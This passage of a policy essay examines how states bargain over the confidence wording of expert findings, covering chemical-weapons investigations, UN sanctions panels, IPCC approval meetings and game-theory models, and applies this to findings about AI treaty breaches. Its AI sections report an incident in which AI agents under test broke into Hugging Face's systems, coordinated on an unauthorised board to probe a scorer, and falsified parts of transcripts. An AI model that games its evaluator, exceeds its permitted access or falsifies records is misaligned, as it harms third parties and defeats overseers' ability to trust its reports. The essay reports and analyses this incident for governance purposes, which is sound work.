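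Syria was to regain its rights once the OPCW's Director-General reported that Syria had completed every measure. In November 2025, member states loosened this condition. Their decision, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, allowed the Council to restore the rights "taking into account any progress made". They added that the decision set no precedent.

The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, with 67 states sponsoring the decision. Abdulghany notes that 19 of the 26 issues the Secretariat had raised were still unresolved ten days earlier. States had good reasons to be flexible, because the new government had opened sites and declared weapons that Assad's government had hidden. They still made a political judgement about how much progress was enough, and they did so without reopening the team's findings about past attacks.

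### Where the pressure fell

| Body | Who writes | Who approves the wording | Can the accused state block? | Graded terms | Where pressure fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel on North Korea, 2009–2024 | Eight experts | The experts, by consensus | North Korea could not; Russia and China could block text or publication | No fixed scale | Text, appointments, publication, mandate, response |
| MSMT, since 2024 | Eleven governments | The same governments | No | "High confidence", once for the whole report | Legitimacy |
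| Joint UN–OPCW mechanism, 2015–2017 | Its investigators | No state | Syria could not; Russia, its ally, could veto renewal | Sufficient, substantial or overwhelming evidence | Mandate |
| OPCW investigation team, since 2019 | OPCW staff | No state | No, but Syria refused access until Assad fell | "Reasonable grounds to believe" | Mandate, budget, access, response |

One might expect states that cannot change a text to fight over the investigators' mandate, appointments and budget, and over the response to the findings. The chemical weapons cases fit this expectation well. Russia could not edit the joint mechanism's findings, and it vetoed the mechanism's renewal. When the OPCW's team replaced the mechanism, the opponents contested the new mandate and the budget.

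The North Korea panel fits this pattern less well. Russia and China had considerable influence over its text, yet governments also fought over its members, its coordinator and finally its existence. Letting states bargain over wording does not keep them from applying pressure elsewhere. The bargaining may have delayed the fight over the mandate, since the panel lasted 15 years and the joint mechanism only about two. But Russia's interests changed when it began to need North Korean weapons, so the difference could have little to do with wording.

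States also dispute mandates for reasons unrelated to what experts write. In May 2025, six of the Security Council's 15 members abstained on renewing the sanctions on South Sudan. Security Council Report's *Briefing by the Outgoing Chairs of the Security Council’s Subsidiary Bodies* (2025) attributes the abstentions to persistent divisions over the sanctions regime.

Voting rules better explain which attacks succeeded. In the Security Council, Russia's veto was enough to end the joint mechanism and, later, the North Korea panel. At the OPCW, Russia and its allies needed a majority they did not have, so the investigation team survived. The team is protected only while enough states support it, and their votes could not get it into Syria while Assad refused.

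The public accounts of these disputes contain no case in which a state got an investigator's stated degree of certainty lowered. This is partly because the North Korea panel had no fixed scale and the OPCW's team has only one threshold, "reasonable grounds". A state that wanted a weaker term from the team would have to convince it that the evidence fell short of that threshold, and then the team would not name a perpetrator.

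## What bargaining and voting models predict

Real disputes over confidence terms differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why one term survived and another didn't. In a model, one can change a single rule and keep everything else the same. Models are far simpler than any approval meeting, but they help clarify the effects of a right to block and what readers can infer from a negotiated term.

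### A model in which anyone can block

Suppose a draft gives a finding "very high confidence", and five delegations have to agree on the confidence term. One wants "medium", one wants "high" and three want "very high". Each delegation likes a term less the further it is from the one it prefers. Any delegation can block a term. The authors have no vote, but they can also block a term by refusing to endorse the text. If every term is blocked, the meeting deletes the confidence term and keeps the rest of the sentence.

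A term therefore passes only if everyone prefers it to deletion. Suppose the delegation that wants "medium" would put up with "high" but would rather have no term than "very high". The other four would accept any term rather than lose it. The result then depends on the authors and the voting rule:

| Rule | Terms the authors accept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can block | "High" or "very high" | "High" |
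| Anyone can block | Only "very high" | No term |
| Majority vote of delegations | Makes no difference | "Very high" |

If the authors would accept "high", they will propose it, because it is the strongest term the strictest objector accepts. The three delegations that want "very high" can't change this, even with thirty more on their side. If the authors accept only "very high", no term suits both them and the objector, so the confidence term is dropped, much as it was in Brussels. In the model, all five delegations, including the objector, would have preferred "high" to no term.

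Under majority voting, the middle delegation's preferred term wins. When the five delegations are ordered from the weakest preferred term to the strongest, the third wants "very high", so that term has a majority against any other. The authors get the term they want here only because most delegations happen to agree with them. If three of the five had wanted "medium", "medium" would have won, whatever the evidence. With a veto, the authors could at least have held out for deletion.

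Both sides also have a reason to bluff. The objector can pretend to prefer no term to "high", hoping the authors will offer "medium". The authors can pretend to accept nothing below "very high". If both keep bluffing until time runs out, the term disappears even though everyone would have accepted "high".

The default, meaning the wording that stands unless everyone agrees to change it, matters as much as the veto. If the default is the authors' term with a footnote naming the objector, the authors lose nothing by holding out, so the objector has to persuade them that the evidence is weaker than they thought. "Very high" then stays in the text, even though the parties and the evidence are the same. Publishing without approval, as UNEP did in 2025, puts authors in a similar position.

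### Why likelihood terms are easier to lower than to raise

In the model, how far a term can move depends on what the authors will accept. If they insist only that the sentence be true, the IPCC's overlapping likelihood ranges make it much harder for them to refuse a weaker term than a stronger one.

Delegations have more room to understate an outcome when it is more probable. If an event has a 95% probability, a delegation that wants to replace "extremely likely" can choose among three weaker terms that are also true. At 70%, "likely" is the strongest true term.

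The same happens at the low end of the scale. An event with a 3% chance fits the terms "extremely unlikely", "very unlikely" and "unlikely", so changing the wording to "unlikely" makes the event sound more probable while the sentence stays true. Germany's request in Paris to call an abrupt change in Atlantic currents "unlikely" would have made it sound more probable in this way. The overlap therefore favours less informative terms, which can make a probable harm sound less likely or a remote one more likely.

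Delegations have some room to strengthen a term near a boundary, because Mastrandrea and colleagues describe the boundaries as "fuzzy". Authors could probably defend "very likely" for an event at 88%. The guidance also recommends a numerical range, such as 90–95%, over a term when authors have enough information. A delegation could still ask for a wider range, but readers would notice that change more easily than a switch from one familiar word to another.

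None of this applies to confidence terms, which have no overlapping ranges. If meetings lower these terms more often than they raise them, the cause must be the veto, the politics or the evidence.

### What readers should infer from "high confidence"

Take "high confidence" as an 80% chance of being correct and "very high" as 95%, in line with the IPCC's 2005 definitions. Suppose the authors rate 100 findings at each level, and governments get half of the "very high" ones lowered to "high".

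The summary then has 150 findings with "high confidence", of which 50 started as "very high". If a reader picks one of the 150 at random, there is a one-in-three chance that the authors originally rated it higher. The chance that the finding is correct is (100 × 80% + 50 × 95%) ÷ 150, or 85%.

The correction is smaller if governments lower fewer findings:

| Share of "very high" findings lowered to "high" | Chance that a published "high" was "very high" | Chance that the claim is correct |
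|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 80% |
| One in ten | 9% | 81% |
| One in four | 20% | 83% |
| Half | 33% | 85% |
| All | 50% | 88% |

Readers who make this correction will be right on average but wrong about each finding. They will give 85% to all 150 findings, although the authors put 50 of them at 95% and 100 at 80%. Bargaining over some findings therefore makes careful readers too confident in others that nobody disputed.

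The upper rows are probably more realistic for the IPCC. In the 2013 report on physical science, the approved summary was no less confident on average than the chapters, which would be surprising if governments had lowered half of the strongest findings. But by then the IPCC no longer defined confidence levels numerically, so the percentages apply only loosely. Janzwood also notes criticism that authors applied the scales inconsistently in the fifth assessment, so some of the variation behind a published "high" comes from authors rather than governments.

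Missing terms can also mislead readers in the opposite direction. Suppose that of every ten sentences without a confidence term, nine are facts that the authors put at 99%, and one is a finding that they put at 95% but whose "very high" was removed in the meeting. A reader who can't tell them apart should give each sentence almost 99%, which is more than the authors gave the finding.

### How a dispute over evidence can serve a bargain

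A delegation that wants a weaker term for political reasons can raise plenty of scientific objections because of the way evidence combines. If a claim starts at even odds, evidence that would by itself raise its probability to 80% multiplies the odds by four, because 80% is 4 to 1. Three such lines of evidence give odds of 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, which is about 98%. The authors in Brussels defended "very high" with this kind of reasoning.

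Multiplying the odds works only if the lines of evidence are independent. If the third study just reuses the second's data, it adds nothing, and the odds are 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If all three use the same data, the odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

A delegation that wants "high" can therefore ask whether the lines of evidence are independent. The question is fair and takes time to answer. With these numbers, the delegation should get "high" only if all three lines turn out to be the same, since 94% still counts as "very high".

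But the answer also depends on how plausible the claim was initially. If the odds started at 1 to 4 against the claim, three independent lines of evidence raise them to 16 to 1, or 94%. If one line repeats another, the odds rise only to 4 to 1, or 80%, and the right term is now "high". Two delegations could agree about every study and still disagree about the term because they started from different, unstated odds.

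A delegation with a political aim can choose the starting point and degree of overlap that give the answer it wants. If it wants a stronger term, it can ignore a flaw that the studies share. Authors can reduce this freedom by stating their assumptions beforehand in the chapter's traceable account.

### What an interested party will reveal

Some arguments at approval meetings rest on information that others can't check. In Brussels, for example, China said that scientists in its own delegation disagreed with the authors. Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender loses nothing by sending it and nobody can verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a listener can learn from such messages when the speaker has a stake in the result.

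In one model, a sender knows where the truth lies on a scale, and a receiver who does not know makes a decision that affects them both. The sender wants a somewhat higher decision than the truth justifies. If the receiver believed every report, the sender would exaggerate each one, so the receiver cannot take precise reports at face value. The sender can still honestly reveal which interval the truth lies in, but nothing more precise.

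Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, works through the standard example. The truth is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual decision and the decision that side wants. Each interval must then be longer than the one below it by four times the sender's bias.

With a bias of 0.1, the sender can credibly distinguish at most two intervals, from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 1. The receiver chooses the midpoint of the reported interval, either 0.15 or 0.65. A sender who knows the truth is exactly 0.3 wants a decision of 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints, so it gains nothing by misreporting. With a bias of 0.05, the sender can distinguish up to three intervals. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the receiver learns nothing from the report.

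The intervals are reversed for a delegation that wants findings to sound weaker. With the same bias of 0.1, it reveals only whether the strength of the evidence is below or above 0.7. "The evidence is weak" then covers 70% of the scale and "the evidence is strong" only 30%, so the meeting learns more when the delegation says the evidence is strong.

A scale with only a few terms can help because it makes slight exaggeration hard. Wolitzky also considers a case where the truth has only four possible values, each a quarter apart. Claiming the next value up would overshoot the target of a sender whose bias is no more than half a step, so that sender tells the truth. But this works because the truth itself comes in steps. The strength of evidence for a climate finding varies continuously, so a delegation could still push borderline cases down a grade.

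A receiver may also learn more from two informed senders who can expose each other. Wolitzky describes a rule under which the receiver responds to any disagreement with the action that both senders like least, which gives both a reason to be honest. He adds that this is not necessarily realistic. Deleting a disputed term could work as this penalty only if both sides disliked deletion, but some objectors are happy with it.

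Crawford and Sobel's original proof contained errors, but Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, confirmed the theorem and supplied a correct proof. The theorem is harder to apply to the IPCC, where it fits a delegate's claims about unpublished doubts at home much better than it fits arguments about a chapter that everyone in the hall can read.

### Juries that have to agree

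Juries resemble approval meetings because one member can block the result. In 1998 Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published a model in which requiring unanimity makes a jury more likely to convict an innocent defendant, contrary to what many people expect.

Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely at first, each of twelve jurors has a private piece of evidence that is right 80% of the time, and a conviction requires a unanimous vote. One juror's evidence points to innocence. This juror's vote can change the verdict only if the other eleven vote to convict. If they vote according to their evidence, eleven pieces point to guilt and one to innocence, and the odds of guilt are more than a million to one. The juror should therefore vote to convict despite their own evidence. But if other jurors reason the same way, a unanimous verdict no longer means that each of them saw signs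 of guilt.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) summarises this model's result that unanimity leads to more convictions of the innocent and more acquittals of the guilty than many other rules. As juries grow, the risk of a mistake falls towards zero under the other rules but not under unanimity.

A delegate who doubts "very high confidence" could reason the same way and stay silent because a hundred other governments seem satisfied. If many delegates do this, their silence is poor evidence that the term is justified. Consensus could then make a finding sound too certain, whereas most critics of approval fear that findings will not sound certain enough.

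Real jurors talk before they vote, and a jury that can't agree may end in a mistrial. Coughlan added each feature to the model and found that honest voting is then stable under fairly general conditions. With either feature, unanimity leads to fewer errors than any other rule.

However, Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, explain that the result for talking holds when jurors who had seen all the evidence would want the same verdict. If they would want different verdicts, and everyone knows this, they will not share all their evidence under any voting rule.

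Austen-Smith and Feddersen then asked what happens when jurors don't know one another's leanings. In their example, each of three jurors has one piece of evidence. Cautious jurors want to convict only if all three pieces point to guilt, while less cautious jurors need only one. A less cautious juror whose own evidence points to innocence therefore still wants to convict if either of the other pieces points to guilt.

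Under unanimity, this juror can safely lie about having seen evidence of guilt, because any juror can veto a conviction. The lie may persuade a cautious colleague to convict. If the discussion then reveals that no one else has any evidence of guilt, the juror can still vote to acquit.

Under majority rule, the same lie could lead two less cautious colleagues to convict someone whom all three would otherwise have acquitted, and the liar's single vote could not stop them. If the evidence is right 80% of the time, both types of juror do best to be honest as long as each colleague's chance of being cautious is between about 36% and 64%. Under unanimity, full honesty is possible only if everyone knows that all jurors always want the same verdict.

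Gerardi and Yariv (2006), in *Deliberative Voting*, allowed any form of discussion and any number of options, which brings the model closer to a choice among several confidence terms. They found that the same results are possible under every voting rule that gives no member a veto. Members can settle on an option while talking and then all vote for it, so that no single vote can change the result. Under unanimity a single vote can change it, and fewer results are possible. The theorem does not predict which of the possible results a committee will reach.

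All these models assume that members can lie about their evidence. *Deliberation with Evidence* (Mathis, 2011) instead lets members prove what they know. This reverses the ranking of voting rules, and unanimity becomes the only rule that always promotes full disclosure. Of the jury models, this one is closest to an IPCC meeting, where authors can point to a published study and delegations can point to an error in a chapter.

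The economics paper *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and provable evidence as two ends of a continuum. An approval meeting probably falls somewhere between them. Delegates who misquote a chapter can expect an author to correct them, but a vague report of what scientists at home believe is hard to correct.

### Where approval meetings differ from the models

Even in a laboratory, people follow the theory only approximately. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, put people in groups of three or six. Under unanimity, many voted for the equivalent of a conviction when their own evidence pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. But group decisions matched the theory less closely than individual votes did. Gerardi and Yariv add that when participants could talk first, they revealed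 much, but not all, of their evidence.

In another well-known experiment, by Goeree and Yariv, groups that could talk freely usually reached full agreement, and the voting rule hardly mattered. Saral (2022) points out that most real-life communication takes time or effort. At an approval meeting, discussion gets harder through the last night, when few delegates are still awake and time spent arguing over one sentence leaves less for the others.

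In the jury models, each member also has a separate piece of evidence. Delegations mostly read the same draft, so a hundred governments accepting "very high confidence" does not amount to a hundred independent checks of the finding. Delegations also do not start with fixed preferences about the term. When China pointed out that the examples about marine life had only high confidence, the others may have changed their minds because the point was good, which cannot happen in the blocking model.

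Delegations can also bargain over more than a single confidence term. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reports that agreement on an outline at the IPCC's October 2025 session in Lima depended on a promise to hold an expert meeting on ocean-based carbon dioxide removal. A government might similarly accept "very high" in one sentence in return for a footnote in another. It can also ask for a narrower claim without changing the confidence term, as happened with the finding on extinction. When both the claim and the term can change, there may be no middle delegation whose preference beats every alternative in a majority vote.

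The blocking model's main weakness is that it predicts too many lowered terms. If one determined objector were enough, the authors would have had to give way or lose the term repeatedly in 2021 and 2023, but the Bulletin's summaries of those sessions contain no clear case of either. The model leaves out the goodwill an objector loses. It also treats deletion as automatic, but in a real meeting the objector has to outlast the delegations that want to keep the term.

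## What existing AI bodies and proposals suggest about state-approved breach findings

No international body appears to make AI breach findings that states must approve. Two international expert groups regularly assess AI, but they report on risks and evidence rather than on whether anyone has broken a rule, and governments do not approve the wording of their reports. Predictions of how states would treat a breach finding therefore have to rest on these reports, investigations of AI incidents, and the older cases.

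### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The UN Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

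According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. Governments had adopted the resolution by consensus, but, as Minkara records, the Assembly voted on the appointments in February 2026. The panel includes two members each from the United States and China and one from Russia. Its members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs.

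The resolution gives states no procedure for approving or changing the panel's text. The panel presents a yearly report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting of up to two days, and its co-chairs hear governments' views in the General Assembly up to twice a year. The United Nations describes the findings as "not subject to UN review or approval".

Governments could still apply pressure elsewhere, as they did with sanctions panels and chemical weapons investigators. They can nominate members and contribute money. At a review scheduled for 2027, the General Assembly may also decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference.

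Pressure can also come from sources other than states. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleges that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. Such ties would not by themselves show that anyone changed a finding, but a company that disliked a finding could easily use them to attack it.

### How the panel expresses certainty

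In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report, which it describes as "a broad consensus among its members", though no member has to endorse every point. The executive summary and the chapter on evidence gaps express certainty in ordinary words. For example, the panel writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that science "cannot yet say with confidence" whether AI's productivity gains on single tasks will add up across an economy. Readers can't tell from the first statement whether "may" means a 5% or a 50% chance.

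The panel was also cautious about making accusations. A box on elections describes cloned voices of "a sitting Head of State" and a platform that reportedly favoured one presidential candidate, but names neither the leader nor the platform. The panel mentions only in a footnote that one of the elections was in Romania. It adds that the platform disputed the findings and that experts disagree about AI's role in such cases. This may be ordinary UN caution rather than a response to any government.

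In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did name a company in its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief examines an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It treats the incident as a warning about how people could lose control of AI. It describes what the agents did as fact and gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. Under IPCC guidance, authors also leave out a likelihood they have no basis for, so the missing probability is not a sign of political pressure.

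Even so, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief's wording makes the agents responsible for what the company did. One of their examples is "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail", which refers to the software store that OpenAI's agents used. They would rather hold companies liable than treat the incident mainly as a technical problem with the model.

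The brief does discuss liability, so the complaint is partly about emphasis. But whether a sentence is about the company or its agents would matter a great deal in a breach finding. Investigators might be almost certain that a company's agents entered another company's systems and much less certain that the company failed to take reasonable care. A state could keep the words "high confidence" and ask only that the sentence be about the agents rather than the company.

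The panel could not make a breach finding under its present mandate, because it does not set or enforce rules, and neither does the Global Dialogue. The resolution also limits the panel to non-military AI, so a finding about a model trained by an army would fall outside its work.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the other main assessment, the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a summit the UK held in 2023. In the second edition, Bengio (2026) describes an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India and the European Union. These advisers gave "technical feedback only". A government's nominee could therefore tell the writers that a claim was too strong, but the writers did not need the nominee's agreement.

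The first edition, from 2025, sometimes describes how far experts agree. For example, it says "high-level consensus has emerged" that people should judge the risks of openly released AI by how much they add to existing risks. This wording is closer to the IPCC's rating for agreement than to a confidence term, since experts can agree even when the evidence is weak.

The writers may also use research that has not been peer reviewed, judging it by criteria such as originality and how openly the researchers describe their methods. This is sensible in a fast-moving field, but it would make their findings easier to challenge in an approval meeting. In Paris, IPCC authors could answer a point about tropical cyclones by noting that it relied on a statement that had not been peer reviewed, whereas AI experts would often be relying on unreviewed work themselves.

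### Proposals that borrow from the IPCC

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) argues that existing reports gather evidence about AI but that nobody has a proper process for forming a scientific consensus on it. The paper proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, lead that process, starting with a permanent working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after.

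Bommasani takes several lessons from the IPCC, including a broad call for experts and a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty, but would not have governments approve the results. The paper also rules out the international AI summits as a venue because they are too political.

According to Bommasani's paper, IPCC scientists can veto any change to a summary that does not reflect the scientific consensus. Many meetings work roughly this way, but the IPCC's rules only require the meeting to consult the authors, and in Brussels the authors could not keep "very high confidence". Anyone who copied the rules would therefore get weaker protection than the paper describes.

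The paper also repeats the criticism that groups that need consensus tend to concentrate on expected outcomes they can quantify, and may leave out or play down extreme ones. This applies strongly to AI because experts disagree most about its extreme risks. A body that needed everyone's agreement could therefore say the least about the breaches that states would most want to know about.

Bommasani includes where to set thresholds among his example questions for NeurIPS. An order by President Biden required reports on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Some researchers think such a threshold works if governments apply it well, others think computing power predicts risk too poorly, and others would use it only alongside other measures. The paper does not say who would rule that a developer had crossed a threshold.

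METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has a proposal closer to a breach finding. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log cases in which agents misbehave and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct or at least review these investigations. METR had a chance to try this within weeks of proposing it.

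### How METR worded its findings about OpenAI's agents

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the attack on Hugging Face for METR. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts of single agents' actions and reasoning. Their core findings carry no graded terms. They express their certainty sentence by sentence:

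| Finding | How they word their certainty |
|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack | "Roughly" |
| The agents wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, more than to steal answers | The attack "seemed primarily motivated by" this |
| About 60% of messages and files concerned the attack by the afternoon of 11 July | "We estimate" |
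| The scorer did not in fact check how agents had obtained their answers | "Our understanding is" |
| Many agents stopped early on 12 July | "We don't know why" |

This wording is clear and fits each finding well, but governments could easily bargain over it. If a government asked the investigators to change "seemed" to "may have been", no published definition would show how much certainty the sentence had lost. A change from "high" to "medium confidence" would at least be obvious to anyone who saw both versions.

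Wijk and colleagues sometimes broadened a claim because they could not support a narrower one. For example, the AI classifier that sorted the messages was especially bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so the researchers combined the two categories in a graph and explained why. IPCC delegations have also broadened claims, but readers of an approved summary usually get no explanation.

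The evidence had other weaknesses. Some of the agents' messages were missing, and the investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI's agents had also falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale. Climate scientists also deal with faulty records, but not with records falsified by the thing they are studying.

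OpenAI had no vote on the findings, but it influenced the text. It set the dates the investigation covered, could remove any non-public information, and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues also changed "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" after comments from the company. They stand by their main claims, but say that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

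Few investigators are this open about pressure on their own text. Outsiders still can't tell whether any claim became less certain, because the investigators' earlier reports to OpenAI were private. OpenAI's cooperation also improved the findings. The company first planned for two days on site, then invited the team back twice and provided more data. On the last visit, the investigators learned that one of the agents had a name they had mistaken for a phase of the agents' project.

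OpenAI published its own account the same day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the company had still not disclosed some things. An accused party that holds most of the evidence can decide what the investigators see, and so affect a confidence term before anyone has written it.

### One finding under four procedures

Suppose states have agreed to limit the computing power a developer may use to train a model. Experts conclude with "high confidence" that a developer in State A has exceeded the limit. They have satellite images of a data centre, figures for its electricity use, records of chip purchases, and an intelligence report from State B, a rival of State A. State A replies that the chips were mostly running finished models for customers, which the agreement allows.

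If states have to approve the finding line by line and by consensus, State A can object to every version of it. A government that dislikes a climate finding may settle for a weaker confidence term, but State A would rather have no finding than one with even "low confidence", so there may be no term that all the states would accept. If they approve anything, they will probably keep the experts' term but attach it to a claim that accuses no one and that nobody disputes, such as "some large data centres may need closer monitoring (high confidence)".

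State A might accept a real finding if the alternative were worse, for instance if other states were ready to cut off its chip supply. It would then have a reason to bargain for "medium" confidence, and the final wording would depend partly on how credible the threat was.

Under a procedure modelled on US intelligence estimates, technical institutes from eight states would review the draft together, and each would print its own rating. Five might find a breach with high confidence. Two might find one with only moderate confidence because they distrust the report from State B. State A's institute would find no breach. Readers would see this split, as they saw the split among US agencies on the origin of COVID-19. No institute could lower another's rating, so State A would have to lobby the other governments, which could put pressure on their own institutes. Whoever ran the joint office could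 also delay the text.

A third possibility is an independent report followed by a vote of states, which is roughly how the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons works. The investigators would send State A their evidence and consider its reply. If State A produced logs showing that customers had used the chips, the investigators should lower their stated confidence or drop the finding. States would then vote on what action to take but could not edit the report.

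Governments would still have to describe the breach in the resolution they were voting on. To win over hesitant governments, its sponsors might write that states were "concerned by reports" of excessive training. The investigators' report would keep its "high confidence" wording, but State A would quote the resolution's much vaguer phrase, which more governments had accepted.

Finally, experts could publish without state involvement, as METR did. No government could change their confidence term, but none would have to respond to it. Without the power to inspect the data centre or make the developer open its records, the experts might also have only enough evidence for "medium confidence", when fuller access would have supported a higher term.

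The table shows who could change the confidence term at each step:

| Step | Line-by-line consensus | Coordination with dissent | Report, then vote | Expert publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | The developer and State A, by withholding data | The same, and institutes that keep intelligence to themselves | The developer and State A, unless inspectors have a right of access | The developer, by setting terms of access |
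| Drafting | The experts, who may expect objections | The drafting institute | The investigators | The authors |
| Review | The experts, after governments comment | Each institute, for its own rating | The investigators, after State A replies | The authors, after the developer and reviewers comment |
| Approval | Any delegation, including State A | Each institute, for its own rating; the joint office can delay release | Nobody | Nobody |
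| Response | Nobody, though governments can disown the text | Nobody, though governments can cite the rating they prefer | Nobody, though the resolution can use weaker words | Nobody, though governments can ignore the finding |

### Would states bargain more than they do over climate?

States would probably bargain more over a breach finding than over a climate finding. The political harm from a climate finding is spread over many countries, whereas a breach finding accuses one state, which has a great deal to lose. That state's rivals would also gain from a stronger confidence term. Most known disputes over IPCC confidence terms involve pressure to weaken them, but here a rival might push for "very high confidence" on the strength of a single source. If the accused state and its rival settled on a term halfway between their demands, readers could learn very little from it about the evidence.

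Much of that evidence would be secret, because State B may refuse to show its intelligence and the developer will call its logs commercially confidential. Delegates could not check such claims against a published chapter, as they can with an IPCC sentence, so they would have little reason to believe much of what they heard.

The experts would also have hardly any literature to consult. In Brussels, the authors could trace a disputed figure to 577 studies. A suspected training run happens only once, and researchers may have published little on how well electricity use distinguishes training from other work. The experts could still have several independent lines of evidence, but they would have to judge the reliability of each largely for themselves. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls methods for evaluating AI underdeveloped and finds that capabilities are growing faster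 than people's ability to measure them.

Few states could check the experts' work. According to the panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Most countries lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models. The states best able to evaluate a finding would therefore often be the accused state or its main rival, and other states would have to decide whom to trust.

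A breach finding could fit on one page, so experts could prepare for every objection, whereas climate authors have to defend thousands of words, sometimes through the night. Reporters could easily follow changes to a single confidence term, and no delegation could trade it for a concession in the next paragraph. Governments could still trade it for something outside the document, such as a tariff or an arms sale, which would be harder to see.

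A red line may also be easier to measure than "dangerous" climate change. If the limit is a number, a developer has either passed it or not, though how much this helps depends on who measures and how.

### When the red line is a number

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

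Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a floor that companies would promise not to go below until they had shown that they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures over time. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

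Kaplan welcomed the proposal but saw problems with basing a limit on loss. Loss covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches the model to write code or solve scientific problems. Companies could therefore stay within the limit and put more effort into reinforcement learning.

Some evidence suggests that this would work. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that the scores of models anyone can download kept rising on an index of capabilities even when perplexity stayed the same. They rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that also held for the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

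Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one measure among several. The post also quotes a METR employee who doubts that perplexity is exactly right but prefers it to counting computing power alone, because much recent progress seems to come from using that power more efficiently. Bommasani notes that people can measure computing power reliably, but that it may be a poor guide to risk.

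The companies were discussing what to measure, and neither accused the other of a breach. If states adopted a perplexity limit, they would next argue about how to measure it. Two models could predict a passage equally well, each with a total −ln *p* of 500, and still have different perplexities. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens, its loss per token is 2.0 and its perplexity is about 7.4. If the other uses longer tokens and needs only 200, its loss is 2.5 and its perplexity is about 12.2. Under a rule that perplexity must not fall below 10, only the first would be in breach. An agreement would therefore have to fix the unit as well as the test passage, and include a way to check that State A had handed over its best model rather than an earlier, weaker version.

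Even with all this settled, measurements have errors. Suppose the limit is a loss of 1.80, and inspectors measure 1.78 for State A's model, just beyond it. If errors follow the usual bell curve and the inspectors have no other information, the chance that the model really crossed the limit depends on the standard error, the typical size of a measuring error:

| Standard error | Chance that the model crossed the limit | Strongest IPCC term that fits |
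|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98% | Extremely likely |
| 0.015 | 91% | Very likely |
| 0.02 | 84% | Likely |
| 0.06 | 63% | More likely than not |

State A can get "extremely likely" changed to "likely" without mentioning the likelihood term, by persuading the others that the standard error is 0.02 instead of 0.01. The discussion will have sounded entirely technical, and State A may even be right about the error.

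This is still better than arguing over the word, because inspectors can repeat a measurement and other laboratories can test the claimed error. States could also agree on the passage, the unit and the margin of error before anyone is accused. Few governments would know then which choice would later favour them, though those with leading AI companies could probably guess.

### How well would safeguards work?

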